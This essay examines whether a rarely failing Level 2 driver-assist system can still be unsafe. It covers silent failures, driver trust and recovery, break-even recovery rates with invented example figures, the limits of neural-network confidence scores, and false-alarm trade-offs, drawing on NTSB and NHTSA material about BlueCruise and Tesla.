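# Can a driver-assist system that rarely fails still be unsafe? Unannounced failures, trust and recovery

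## What partial automation asks of the driver

Partial driving automation steers a car and controls its speed at the same time, while the driver watches the road and takes over whenever the system errs. Ford's BlueCruise and Tesla's Autopilot are examples. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have worried about this division of labor since long before it reached cars. A person supervising a system that almost never errs has almost nothing to do, but may still have to take over within seconds.

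A commuter might use the system on every commute for weeks while it holds the lane, slows for traffic and speeds up again. Then one evening a car is standing still in the lane ahead. The system does not brake or steer, and no sound or other signal inside the car alerts the driver that anything is different.

*Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes a crash on the night of February 24, 2024. A Ford Mustang Mach-E with BlueCruise engaged was traveling at 74.7 mph when it struck a Honda CR-V stopped in the center lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas. The Honda's driver died. Neither the Ford nor its driver braked or swerved. The camera system that tracks the driver's gaze issued no alert in the last five seconds before impact. The module that logs forward-collision warnings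 saved nothing from the crash, so its data can't show whether one sounded. The driver had bought the car new, and it had covered 11,970 miles.

### Who watches and who acts

SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, call it the prevalent scheme, but they found a gap between the clarity it offers and how drivers, carmakers and policymakers understand it. Seppelt and Victor (2016), in *Potential Solutions to Human Factors Challenges in Road Vehicle Automation*, distinguish Levels 2, 3 and 4, the ones that matter here, by whether the design relies on the driver to watch the road and whether it relies on the driver to act when the system cannot handle a situation.

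PAVE (2026), a public-education campaign, tells drivers using partial automation (Level 2), "You must constantly supervise", and adds that they are driving even with their feet off the pedals and their hands off the wheel. BlueCruise is therefore still Level 2, even though it allows hands-free driving. The rule of thumb in Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions*, that anyone who has to pay attention is still driving, works better than the level numbers.

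At Level 3, the driver may stop watching but must take over when the car issues a takeover request. According to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Level 3 Automated Driving*, this usually happens when the feature can no longer do the driving or the conditions it needs no longer hold. The document also describes rare cases, such as a mechanical breakdown, in which the driver must take over without a request. At Level 4, the car has to reach safety without anyone's help. US consumers cannot yet buy a fully autonomous car, although driverless robotaxis operate in several cities, according to the Associated Press' *Systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel* (2026).

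In SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), only features from Level 3 upward perform the complete driving task. A Level 2 system performs part of it, and the driver must still watch for hazards. Seppelt and Victor quote an early definition by the US road-safety regulator under which a Level 2 system "can relinquish control with no advance warning". A system that does so at a dangerous moment therefore still meets that definition, and the driver is responsible for taking over.

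### The terms

A safety-critical failure is an error or omission by the system that leads to a crash unless the driver intervenes, whether or not anything has malfunctioned. After the San Antonio crash and a second one in Philadelphia, Ford pointed out that the investigators had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" (Skores, 2026, *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*). Even if that is true, a car that works as designed can still hit a stopped vehicle if the driver does not intervene. Ford built the car's adaptive cruise control so that, above 65 mph, it does not slow for a vehicle the sensors have never registered as moving. The company explains this choice by the risk of braking for things that are not there.

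A silent failure is a safety-critical failure that the system does not announce, or announces too late to help. The Ford in San Antonio was traveling at highway speed, about 110 feet per second, so a chime half a second before impact would have come too late to help.

Reliability here means a low rate of safety-critical failures per mile driven with the system on. In Axios' *Cars could get more dangerous before they get safer*, the engineering psychologist Michael Nees remarks that even a system that is "99% reliable" would produce many incidents across millions of people and miles. He is right, but the percentage is ambiguous without a unit. It could describe a system that handles 99% of stopped vehicles or one that completes 99% of trips without trouble, and those are very different systems.

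Monitoring means watching the road and the system closely enough to notice when to intervene. Trust is the driver's expectation that the system will handle the situations it meets, and it is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Seppelt and Victor name calibrating trust as the main human factors concern at Level 2.

Calibration is hard because drivers mostly learn what a system can do by using it. Seppelt and Victor note that some limits appear often and others rarely. For example, a system may lose faded lane markings every week but encounter an animal it cannot detect only once in years. Drivers learn about the lane markings through use, and the owner's manual is supposed to cover the rarer limits. But the Mach-E's manual omitted the fact that the cruise control does not respond to stationary vehicles above 65 mph. Its advice that drivers keep their eyes on the road at all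 times is sound, but it does not tell them where the system is weak.

Trust can also be right on average but wrong when the system fails. A driver who expects the next mile to pass without trouble will be correct almost every time, but has no way to tell which mile will be the exception.

### Two meanings of "unsafe"

People who call a driver-assist system unsafe may mean that the same driver would crash less on the same roads without it, or that its users crash more than they would with a reasonable design. Suppose a system prevents ten crashes and causes four, and a modest change would have avoided three of the four. Its owners are better off with it than without it, but it is still a poor design.

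The Associated Press reported that Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, said hands-free systems work mainly as conveniences and do not improve safety. She was comparing them with unaided driving, whereas her agency's written findings concern design. The NTSB found "safety-critical design gaps." For example, BlueCruise keeps running after the driver has switched off automatic emergency braking, and a driver can set it to cruise at up to 20 mph above the posted limit. One can judge those design choices without knowing whether BlueCruise users crash more or less than other people. Ford's statement about defects addresses neither the safety of the design nor safety compared with unaided driving.

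The best reply to the critics is that unaided drivers are imperfect too. Seppelt and Victor, who are critics themselves, insist that imperfect automation has to be compared with imperfect drivers, and cite a federal survey that attributed 94% of crashes to driver-related reasons. The comparison is fair, but the figure is weaker evidence for Level 2 than it seems. It does not estimate how many crashes a partial system would prevent, and a Level 2 car still has a driver, who now has a different job and may pay less attention. Seppelt and Victor acknowledge the driver's continuing role when they propose to assess driver and car as a single unit.

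### The argument in steps

The case against relying on a low failure rate has five premises.

1. Safety-critical failures are rare.
2. Some of them are silent.
3. A long run without failure raises the driver's trust.
4. A driver who trusts the system more monitors it less.
5. A driver who monitors less recovers from fewer of the silent failures.

If all five hold, a low failure rate is not enough to show that the system is safe, because rare failures also leave the driver less ready to take over.

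Engineers can check how often a system fails and whether it gives notice. The claims about trust, watching and recovery are psychological, and any one of them could be false even if the others are true. Drivers might trust a car completely and still watch the road, out of habit or because the car's alerts remind them to. They might also look away often and still look up in time to recover.

The argument depends heavily on failures being silent. If the car announced every failure early enough, the driver would still have to be able to respond, but it would matter far less whether they had been watching. Level 3 relies on such warnings, so Seppelt and Victor call silent failures "incompatible" with it. At Level 2, the driver has to detect failures by watching.

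This argument has a weak and a strong version. The weak version is that reliability alone does not make a system safe. It needs little support, because crash risk depends on how often drivers fail to recover as well as on how often the system fails, and recovery is not guaranteed. It would hold even if trust had no effect on attention, since two systems with the same failure rate could still differ in how well they warn the driver. In the University of York's *Driver assist*, Richard Hawkins observes that the safety case (the argument that a product is safe enough to use) for many such systems assumes a driver who knows what is happening and can take back control. He writes that neither assumption is necessarily true of ordinary motorists.

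The strong claim is that greater reliability can increase crashes. If failures fall by half, this happens only if the share that drivers fail to catch more than doubles. The five premises imply that drivers catch a smaller share of failures as reliability improves, but not how much smaller. Drivers could become slightly less attentive with every software update while fewer people died each year. The claim also can't hold at every level of reliability, because a system that never fails leaves drivers no failures to miss. We would need measurements to tell whether any real system is in the range where greater reliability increases crashes.

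### From control rooms to cars

Concern about partial automation predates partially automated cars. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote about industrial process plants, with some examples from cockpits. She argued that designers regard the human operator as unreliable and try to remove him, but leave him the tasks they could not work out how to automate. Two of these are watching the automatic system and taking over when it goes wrong.

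Bainbridge thought people were badly suited to both monitoring automation and taking over from it. Operators will not watch automatic controls effectively if the controls have worked acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a written log does not help much, because people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can monitor the controls instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Taking over is also hard, because manual skill fades without use and an operator who has not been running the process lacks an up-to-date picture of it. Bainbridge mentions operators who came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but a driver has no time for this when the car fails to detect a stopped vehicle.

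She also warned that automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control, so she wrote that "automatic systems should fail obviously" rather than decline gracefully. For failures that unfold within seconds and without warning, she did not want a human backup. In those cases, she wrote, "reliable automatic response is necessary, whatever the investment needed", and nobody should build the process if nobody can provide such a response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

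By that standard, Level 2 gives the driver a job that Bainbridge would have given to a machine. The parallel is imperfect because a plant operator learns about a fault through instruments, while a driver can see the hazard through the windshield. In San Antonio, a Chevrolet ahead of the Ford changed lanes quickly and missed the Honda. Drivers can see such warnings if they are watching the road, so safety depends heavily on whether they watch.

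Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, describe an irony in Bainbridge's sense as a solution that makes a problem worse. The problem she had in mind was the operator's job. Her closing irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training their operators. This is a claim about what reliable automation demands of people. She did not argue that reliable plants have more accidents, so support for that stronger claim has to come from elsewhere.

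Seppelt, who worked at a human factors consultancy, and Victor, who led safety research on automated vehicles at Volvo Cars, applied the idea to cars. Their chapter grew out of a 2015 symposium session at which more than 100 specialists ranked the open research questions. Four of the top five concerned what the car should tell the driver. One of the chapter's section headings begins "The Better the Automation, the Less Attention Drivers Will Pay", and Seppelt and Victor add in the same heading that these drivers will be less able to resume control. They attribute this, much as Bainbridge did, to people watching a machine less closely once it has worked properly for a long time.

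"Better" there can mean that a car automates more of the driving or that it does the same share with fewer failures. The main review that Seppelt and Victor cite compared different amounts of automation in fields such as aviation and process control, but they explain its findings by reliability. The amount of automation and its reliability often rise together in practice, but evidence that people lose track of a task when a machine does more of it doesn't by itself show that greater reliability has the same effect.

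Seppelt and Victor describe a dilemma in which drivers make errors without automation, but their performance with it worsens as the automation improves. They do not conclude that better automation means more crashes, and they think a well-designed Level 2 system can make driving safer overall, provided it keeps the driver engaged. They are most critical of Level 3, which lets drivers stop watching the road but still relies on them as the backup. One of their two proposals is to skip Level 3 and stay with supervised systems until Level 4 is ready.

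Journalists have been less careful to distinguish inattention from harm. Axios says only that more reliable automation leaves drivers less prepared. The Irish Times' *The very human problem with not-quite-self-driving cars* (2024) claims in a subheading that better systems make people more complacent "and dangerous". The article gives evidence that attention drifts, but this doesn't show that better systems lead to more harm.

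## How failure rate and driver recovery combine into crash risk

The rate of crashes caused by a system's failures equals its failure rate multiplied by the share of failures from which drivers do not recover. To use invented numbers, if a system has a safety-critical failure once every 10,000 miles and drivers fail to recover from one failure in 50, its failures cause one crash every 500,000 miles.

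A car can also crash when the system has done nothing wrong, for instance because another driver runs a red light. Adding those crashes gives the full rate with the system on:

crashes per mile = a + λq

Here λ (lambda) is the failure rate, q is the non-recovery rate, and a is the rate of crashes that system failures did not cause. A failure counts toward q whether the driver never looks up, looks up without understanding what the car is doing, or brakes half a second too late, because the car crashes in each case.

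Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, apply the same product to self-driving prototypes supervised by a human. They add that λ and q are linked because supervising becomes harder as the automation matures. Their paper is about test programs, but they suggest that a similar analysis could work for advanced cars sold to the public.

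### The break-even recovery rate

Unaided drivers also crash, at a rate b. The system makes driving safer only if a + λq is below b. This means the rate of crashes its failures add, λq, must be lower than the rate of crashes it prevents when it works, b − a.

Dividing by λ gives (b − a)/λ, the largest share of failures that can go unrecovered if the system is to break even. The driver must therefore recover from at least 1 − (b − a)/λ of all failures.

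To estimate a realistic b, *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) divides about 6.7 million police-reported US crashes a year by 3.2 trillion miles of driving. This gives 2.1 crashes per million miles, or roughly one every 500,000 miles. The figure is an average over all kinds of road and excludes unreported crashes.

Suppose again that the system fails once every 10,000 miles, and that a is zero. An unaided driver would crash once every 500,000 miles, a distance over which the system would fail 50 times. To crash no more often than that, a driver using the system could miss only one failure in 50, so the break-even recovery rate is 98%. A driver who caught 97 failures out of 100 would crash 50% more often than without the system.

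Setting a to zero makes the system look safer than it is, because it assumes that the car never crashes for any other reason. If other causes still produce one crash every million miles, the break-even rate rises to 99%. If a is as large as b, the system can't make driving safer, no matter how well the driver recovers.

| One failure every | Recovery needed to match unaided driving (b = 1 in 500,000 miles, a = 0) |
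|---|---|
| 100 miles | 99.98% |
| 1,000 miles | 99.8% |
| 10,000 miles | 98% |
| 100,000 miles | 80% |
| 500,000 miles | 0% |

As failures become rarer, drivers need to catch a smaller share of them, which is a valid argument for reliability. But the system can still become unsafe if the share drivers actually catch falls faster than the share they need to catch.

### When rarer failures cause more crashes

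If a stays the same, rarer failures lead to more crashes only when q grows by a larger factor than λ shrinks.

The table below follows three versions of an invented system, with a set to zero.

| Version | One failure every | Driver fails to recover from | One crash every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 100 miles | 1 failure in 10,000 | 1,000,000 miles |
| Middle | 10,000 miles | 1 failure in 50 | 500,000 miles |
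| Late | 1,000,000 miles | 1 failure in 4 | 4,000,000 miles |

From the early version to the middle one, failures become 100 times rarer but the non-recovery rate grows 200-fold, so crashes double. From the middle version to the late one, failures again become 100 times rarer, but the non-recovery rate grows only 12.5-fold, so crashes fall by a factor of eight.

The middle version crashes twice as often as the early one, at one crash per 500,000 miles, which is the same rate as unaided driving. An upgrade can therefore make a system worse than its predecessor without making it worse than no system. In this example, though, any crashes from other causes would make the middle version worse than driving unaided.

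A year of driving would give someone little evidence of whether they own the middle or the late version, even though one crashes eight times as often as the other. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year with the system on would experience 120 failures a year in the early version, about one every ten months in the middle version and about one every 83 years in the late version. If failures occur at random, roughly 30% of people driving the middle version would go a year without one, as would almost everyone driving the late version. A carmaker with records from a million cars could easily see the difference.

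In *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman gives a hypothetical example about stop signs. If a car stopped at only half of them, its driver would be ready to brake at every one. If it had stopped at 999 in a row, hardly anyone would be ready to brake when it missed the thousandth.

The better car misses one stop sign in 1,000 and the worse car misses one in two, so the better car's misses are 500 times rarer. Even if its drivers never catch a miss, the better car runs more signs only if the worse car's drivers fail to catch fewer than one miss in 500. This is plausible for people who have to brake at every other sign, but it is a guess about behavior, and the example includes no measurements.

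### The dangerous middle range

The non-recovery rate cannot exceed 1, so failures can't cause more crashes than there are failures. Any system with λ below b − a is therefore safer than unaided driving, even if the driver never recovers from a failure. For example, if b is one crash per 500,000 miles and a is zero, a system that fails less often than once every 500,000 miles is safer than unaided driving.

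A system can therefore be dangerous only in a middle range of reliability, where it fails often enough for the driver's help to matter but rarely enough for the driver to have become bad at giving it. The upper limit of this range can be calculated, but the lower limit has to be measured because it depends on the reliability at which real drivers first drop below the break-even recovery rate.

A system that still needs supervision is far from the reliable end of the range. A car that can go 500,000 miles without needing help already drives about as safely as a person. A carmaker would need about 1.5 million miles without a failure to be 95% confident that its car had reached that level.

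The threshold also depends on the crash rate used for comparison. Reid, Neish and Manning (2022), in *Localization & Mapping Requirements for Level 2+ Autonomous Vehicles*, favor civil aviation's safety record as the long-term goal for self-driving cars, which would mean roads about a hundred times safer than today's. If the target were a hundredth of today's crash rate, the driver's ability to recover would stop mattering only at one failure every 50 million miles.

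The idea of a dangerous middle predates these calculations. Norman, a specialist in design, recalls arguing in 1990 that automation is most dangerous when it is "mostly there". People would expect it to do its job, and they would be right for hundreds or even thousands of hours before it surprised them. At 50 mph, a thousand hours is 50,000 miles. Without a driver to step in, a car would have to go ten times that far between failures to be as safe as a person driving unaided, so the driver would still be needed.

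In 2017 the engineer Frank Flemisch and colleagues named such a region the "uncanny and unsafe valley" of automation. They borrowed the term from robotics, where the uncanny valley is the dip in people's comfort with robots that look almost human. In De Gruyter's *Automated Vehicles*, Flemisch and four co-authors suggest that between manual and fully automated driving there is a stretch where drivers trust the car too much and safety falls.

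A partially automated car is at the near edge of the valley when its driver mistakes it for a highly automated one and stops paying attention. A car is at the far edge when it lets the driver disengage but has no adequate way of reaching safety if the driver cannot return, perhaps because of illness. Flemisch and his co-authors do not think the valley is a reason to stop developing automation, because they believe designers can build safeguards to bridge it.

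The valley's horizontal axis is how much of the driving the car does, while λ in the formula is how often the car fails at whatever it does. A car could take on more of the driving and fail more often as a result. The valley therefore isn't direct evidence that rarer failures cause more crashes, although the proposed psychology is similar. *Engaging in NDRTs affects drivers’ responses and glance patterns* (Louw, Kuo and colleagues, 2019) summarizes the 2017 paper as saying that irregular failures lead drivers to trust the car too much. Even drivers who recognize the risk may then be unable to make up for it.

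*Confidence Horizon for a Dynamic Balance Between Drivers and Vehicle Automation* (Herzberger, Usai and Flemisch, 2022) applies similar thinking to a single moment on the road. It compares how much farther the car can drive safely with how far it will travel before the driver could take over. If the car can manage another 300 feet and the driver will be ready after 200, there are 100 feet to spare. If those distances are swapped, nobody is in control for the last 100 feet. In the formula, λ is how often the car reaches its limit, and q is the share of those occasions on which the driver is ready too late.

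Herzberger and his co-authors want the car to make this comparison continuously and to choose between a takeover request and an automatic maneuver. This is a sensible plan for obstacles the car has detected, but it cannot help with a silent failure, in which the car does not detect that it is about to reach the limit of its ability.

### Models that hold the driver's performance fixed

Reid and colleagues at a satellite-navigation company published a risk equation for Level 2 with the same structure as a + λq. They multiply the system's failure rate by the share of failures the driver misses, then add the rate of mechanical faults. They multiply this total by the share of crashes that are fatal, because their target is a rate of fatal crashes.

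Reid and colleagues took their approach from aviation. In one kind of instrument landing, the automation brings the aircraft down to 200 feet and the pilot decides whether to continue. Designers assume the pilot will miss one system fault in four. In a fully automatic landing, the pilot has no time to intervene, so designers assume the pilot will miss every fault. For car drivers, Reid and colleagues assume a miss rate of 40%, rounded up from a takeover failure rate of about 37% in one study.

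They then consider a system that fails about 1.6 times per million miles, as often as human drivers make errors that lead to crashes. They calculate that with a driver supervising this system, driving would be about 2.5 times safer than it is today. Nearly all of that improvement comes from the assumed miss rate of 0.4, since 1 divided by 0.4 is 2.5.

The model assumes that drivers miss 40% of failures (q), however rare failures are. At 1.6 failures per million miles, a person driving 12,000 miles a year would meet one about every 50 years. It is hard to be confident that someone who has gone decades without a failure would catch one 60% of the time. If drivers caught none, the system would be about as safe as an unaided driver, and not much worse, because a system this reliable is already close to the ceiling. In the middle range, an optimistic guess about q could make a system look safe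 when it is far more dangerous than unaided driving.

An older method also allows for false alarms. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, decide whether a person or a machine should detect a failure by choosing the option with the higher expected value. The calculation uses the probability of a failure, the person's and the machine's probabilities of missing a real failure and of reacting to one that isn't there, and how good or bad each possible outcome would be.

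Suppose a car's sensors register 100 million stationary objects, and 1,000 of them are stopped vehicles in the car's path. Suppose missing one of those vehicles does as much harm as 1,000 needless brakings. Drivers miss 20 of the vehicles and never brake needlessly, so the total harm equals 20,000 needless brakings. Automatic braking misses five but brakes needlessly 10,000 times, for a total of 15,000, so it is the better choice. If it braked needlessly 20,000 times, the total would be 25,000 and the drivers would be better.

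These numbers are invented, but they show why false alarms matter so much when real hazards are rare. Ford uses similar reasoning to explain why its cruise control doesn't slow for stationary vehicles at high speed. The argument depends on how often drivers miss the hazards the car ignores. If supervising a reliable system raised their misses from 20 to 40, their total cost would be 40,000, and automatic braking would be the better choice despite its extra false alarms. A carmaker that measured misses in people driving without assistance could therefore make the wrong choice.

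### Severity, exposure and clustering

The formula gives a scraped bumper and a fatal crash the same weight. Reid and colleagues estimate that about one US car crash in 172 is fatal. If one in 50 crashes with a partial system were fatal, perhaps because they happened at highway speed, a system with the same crash rate as unaided driving would have more than three times as many fatal crashes. Carmakers can correct for this by calculating the risk separately for each level of severity.

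Because people choose where to switch the system on, b should be the rate at which the same drivers would crash unaided on the same roads and in the same weather. Suppose that rate were one crash per million miles on the highways where people use the system, instead of one per 500,000. The break-even recovery rate for a system that fails every 10,000 miles would then rise from 98% to 99%. If drivers travel further because the car is more relaxing, their total crashes could rise even while their crashes per mile fall.

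The harm a failure does also depends on where it can happen. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) models driverless cars and varies how often their decision-making software fails in hazardous situations. In the worst case modeled, these failures can occur in every kind of hazardous situation, and the chance of an accident over 9,100 hours of operation exceeds 3%.

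Crash risk also depends on the mix of failures. Koopman distinguishes limits that a driver can foresee and comfortably handle from misbehavior that comes as a surprise. Suppose nine in ten failures involve faded lane markings, and drivers fail to recover from one in 10,000 of these. The remaining one in ten involves a stopped vehicle, and drivers fail to recover from one in five of these. Overall, drivers fail to recover from about one failure in 50.

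Now suppose a software update fixes every lane-marking failure. Drivers behave exactly as before, but only the hard failures are left. Failures become ten times rarer and the overall non-recovery rate rises tenfold, while crashes hardly change. Someone looking only at the totals might wrongly conclude that the update had made drivers complacent. To show that rarity itself harms recovery, researchers have to compare the same kind of failure at different frequencies.

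Failures may also cluster in conditions that are hard for the driver. Suppose they all happen in heavy rain, where drivers fail to recover from one in ten, compared with one in 50 if they happened in clear weather. With a failure every 10,000 miles on average, using the clear-weather figure gives one crash per 500,000 miles, but the true rate is one per 100,000. Clustering can also reduce the risk if drivers learn that the system tends to fail in rain and watch more carefully then.

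For the same reason, a non-recovery rate measured at one failure rate may not apply at another. In the simulator study by Louw and colleagues, drivers eventually responded to every silent failure, but the failures typically came one to three minutes apart and the drivers knew to expect them. Their responses are weak evidence of how a driver who meets one failure a year would respond.

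## Why a system can fail without warning

A car can warn its driver only of a problem it detects. To issue a takeover request for a truck stopped in its lane, the software has to detect the truck, predict a collision and determine that it cannot avoid one. If it misses the truck, it keeps driving as it would on an empty road.

In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) study failures in which the system issues no takeover request because its internal model of the road is wrong. They think these failures are probably more common at Level 2 than failures that come with a request, although most research has tested how drivers respond to requests.

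### From missed hazards to late warnings

Driving software usually identifies objects from sensor data, predicts where they will go, plans a path, and then steers and brakes to follow it. A silent failure can begin at any of these stages, and where it begins affects what the driver could notice.

Sometimes the software never detects the hazard. Low sun, for example, may wash out the camera image so badly that the system can't make out the car ahead. Nothing changes inside the car. The speed holds steady, the steering feels normal and the symbol showing that the system is on stays lit. The driver can see the hazard and may notice that the car isn't slowing down, but can't tell at first whether the system has missed the hazard or will simply brake later than the driver would.

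At 70 mph, a car needs about 550 feet to stop if it brakes gently (at 0.3 g) and about 230 feet if it brakes hard (at 0.7 g). If the system doesn't start braking gently when the driver expects it to, the driver therefore has about three seconds before even hard braking would be too late. In that time, the driver has to decide that the system has failed and get a foot onto the pedal.

In other cases the sensors register the hazard, but the software misclassifies it. It might mistake the side of a trailer for an overhead sign, or a person pushing a bicycle for a cyclist who will soon be out of the way. The software uses the category to predict how the object will move and to decide whether to brake. Ford's cruise control is designed to ignore stationary vehicles at highway speed, which has a similar result. If the car has a screen showing nearby objects, the driver might see the wrong symbol,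 or one that keeps changing. The driver might also feel the car start to brake and then stop braking.

The software can also identify everything correctly and still plan an unsafe path. For example, it might detect a row of construction cones but follow the old lane markings straight through them, or wrongly predict that a merging car will give way. Checking the plan for collisions doesn't help if the check relies on the same wrong prediction. The driver may feel the wheel turn the wrong way, or see that it isn't turning when it should. A screen that shows only detected objects would be falsely reassuring, because it would show every cone in the right place.

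Steering assistance can also drop out with little or no signal. The driver may feel the wheel go slack and see a small symbol change color, but the cruise control may keep holding the speed, so the car still seems to be driving itself. Someone using a hands-free system would not feel the wheel go slack. On a straight road, the car might stay in its lane for several seconds. On a gentle curve with a radius of 1,000 meters, a car that continued straight at 70 mph, starting three feet from the lane line, would begin to leave its lane after about 1.4 seconds.

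Finally, the car may detect the problem too late to warn the driver in time. In *Human Automation Coordination* (Hopkins, 2019), a simulator study, the takeover request came six seconds before the failure. To give six seconds' notice of a stopped vehicle at 70 mph, a car would have to recognize the danger from more than 600 feet away. If it first detects the vehicle at 300 feet, even an instant warning leaves the driver less than three seconds.

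In July 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, asked Tesla how quickly its driver-assist system responds to poor visibility. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asked how long the system takes to recognize something obscuring the view after it first appears, and how long it then takes to decide whether to stay on. NHTSA also asked how long after detection the driver gets an alert, and how long after the alert the system switches off. One slow step could make the warning come too late, even if the other steps were fast.

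### How a system estimates its own confidence

Modern driving software typically recognizes objects with neural networks, programs that learn from labeled examples instead of following rules engineers wrote. For each object it finds, a network scores every category it has learned. A common final step turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to one. A shape in the road might get 0.90 for "car", 0.07 for "truck" and 0.03 for "sign". The software then keeps detections that score above a cutoff and discards the rest.

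These numbers can be misleading when read as probabilities. A network's confidence is calibrated if about 90% of the detections it scores at 0.90 are correct. Training rewards the network for giving high scores to the right labels on its training images, which does not necessarily teach it to recognize an image unlike any of them. If it processes an image of an overturned trailer for the first time, it still has to divide a total of one among the categories it has learned. It might give "sign" 0.97 because the other categories fit even worse.

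A network's confidence scores can be well calibrated on average and still be far too high in certain conditions. Suppose a network makes 10,000 detections with a score of 0.99 and 100 of them are wrong, as the score implies. If all 100 errors are among the 200 of those detections made in low sun, then half of the low-sun detections are wrong despite their 0.99 score, and a carmaker that checked only the overall error rate would miss the problem.

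Confidence scores help even less when the network misses an object. If it fails to distinguish a vehicle from the background, there is no detection to score, so it can assign high confidence to everything it detects and still miss the most important object.

Engineers have other ways to estimate uncertainty. They can run several networks on the same image and treat differing results as a sign of uncertainty, although networks trained on similar data may make the same mistake. They can check successive images against each other, since a truck that disappears between two frames is probably still there. They can also compare different kinds of sensor. If a camera shows an empty lane and radar detects something 200 feet ahead, one of them is wrong, and the software can respond to the conflict without determining which.

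A separate monitor can also check whether the sensor data are good enough to rely on. It only has to detect that the camera images are too poor to reveal a vehicle, not find the missed vehicle itself. But the monitor may itself be a network trained on too few examples of fog. In its letter, NHTSA therefore asks how many images of fog, glare and airborne dust Tesla used to train and test two such monitors, where it set their cutoffs, and how often they were right and wrong.

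### Why more warnings are not a free remedy

A carmaker can catch more failures by lowering the level of doubt that triggers a warning. This also produces more false alarms, and because real failures are rare, false alarms can easily outnumber correct warnings.

Suppose a system has a critical failure once every 100,000 miles, detects 95% of these failures in time to warn the driver, and gives one false alarm every 1,000 miles. Over two million miles, it would warn of 19 of its 20 failures and give 2,000 false alarms, so only 0.94% of its 2,019 warnings would be real. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year with the system on would get a false alarm about once a month and a real warning about once every nine years.

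The table shows what happens to this system's warnings if its failures become more or less frequent while its false alarms stay the same.

| One failure every | Real warnings in 2 million miles | False alarms in 2 million miles | Share of warnings that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 miles | 190 | 2,000 | 8.7% |
| 100,000 miles | 19 | 2,000 | 0.94% |
| 1,000,000 miles | 1.9 | 2,000 | 0.09% |

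Making the car more reliable therefore makes its warnings less believable, unless the carmaker reduces false alarms at the same pace. In the middle row, false alarms would have to become about 100 times rarer for half the warnings to be real.

People who get many false alarms may respond slowly to the next alarm or ignore it, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (2007), Wickens and Colcombe tested the trade-off between false alarms and missed conflicts with student pilots, who kept a cursor on target while watching for aircraft on a collision course. An imperfect alert helped them. It caught 36 of 46 conflicts with 10 false alarms at a neutral setting, and 42 with 16 false alarms at a more sensitive one.

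The pilots complied less with the more sensitive alert, as the cry-wolf effect predicts, but they judged conflicts more accurately and did better on the cursor task. Wickens and Colcombe concluded that missed conflicts were serious enough to justify extra false alarms.

This is a good argument against making alerts too cautious, but it applies poorly to cars. About half the aircraft in the experiment were on a collision course, so even at the sensitive setting 72% of the alerts were real. The experiment can't show how people treat an alert that is real less than 1% of the time.

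Wickens and Colcombe also distinguish compliance, which is responding when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which is assuming all is well when it is silent. A system that misses few conflicts should encourage reliance and free people to attend to something else. In the experiment this was the cursor task, which stood in for flying the aircraft, but in a car it could be a phone. A warning system that catches 95% of failures might therefore leave drivers less prepared for the other 5%.

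Warning earlier also increases false alarms, because predictions are less certain further ahead. Wickens and Colcombe make this point about predicting an aircraft's path, and it also applies to a car that has to judge at 600 feet whether an object is in its lane. With the same sensors, it is hard for a carmaker to give drivers both more time and more accurate warnings.

In a car that brakes by itself, a false alarm causes needless braking. According to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026), NHTSA closed that inquiry on July 2, 2026, citing a low demonstrated hazard. The same day, it wrote to Tesla about warnings that came late or not at all. It asked, among other things, whether software changes that reduced false braking in poor visibility had caused the system to miss more real problems.

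### Cues outside the car

Drivers can sometimes anticipate a silent failure. A driver who sees fog or a line of construction cones may expect the system to struggle, even if the car gives no warning. Other failures, such as a software fault that switches off the steering on a clear, empty road, have no such cue. In Hopkins' simulator, drivers put their hands on the wheel sooner when there were outside cues.

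Cues can also point to a hazard that neither the driver nor the car can see yet. In one of Wang and colleagues' scenarios, a pedestrian steps into the road from behind an advertising board that comes into view about 60 meters away. At 30 mph, a driver covers that distance in about four and a half seconds. An attentive driver might slow down because someone could be behind the board. A driver who waits for the pedestrian to appear loses much of that time.

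A cue helps only if the driver knows what it means. Most drivers would expect fog to cause trouble for the system because it also makes the road harder for them to see. Glare is less obvious because a driver can lower the sun visor and see the car ahead well enough, while the same light blinds a camera behind the windshield. The driver then has no reason to suspect a problem with the system.

Even an obvious cue, such as fog, doesn't tell the driver when the system will fail. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) reports that a Tesla driver said his car did not slow for a railroad crossing in fog as a train was passing, and that he swerved at the last moment. If his account is right, he could see the fog all along and still nearly hit the train.

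### Norman's case for better feedback

In his 1990 paper *The ‘Problem’ with Automation*, the design specialist Norman argued that the trouble came from poor feedback, not from too much automation. Poor feedback leaves people unaware of what the automation is doing until it can no longer handle the situation. His argument counts against concluding that cars should automate less.

One of Norman's examples was a China Airlines 747 that lost power in an outer engine in 1985. The autopilot corrected for the uneven thrust until it reached its limit, and the aircraft then rolled and fell more than 30,000 feet before the crew recovered. Norman compared the autopilot with a human copilot, who would probably have mentioned that the plane needed more and more correction. The captain would then have had time to look for the cause.

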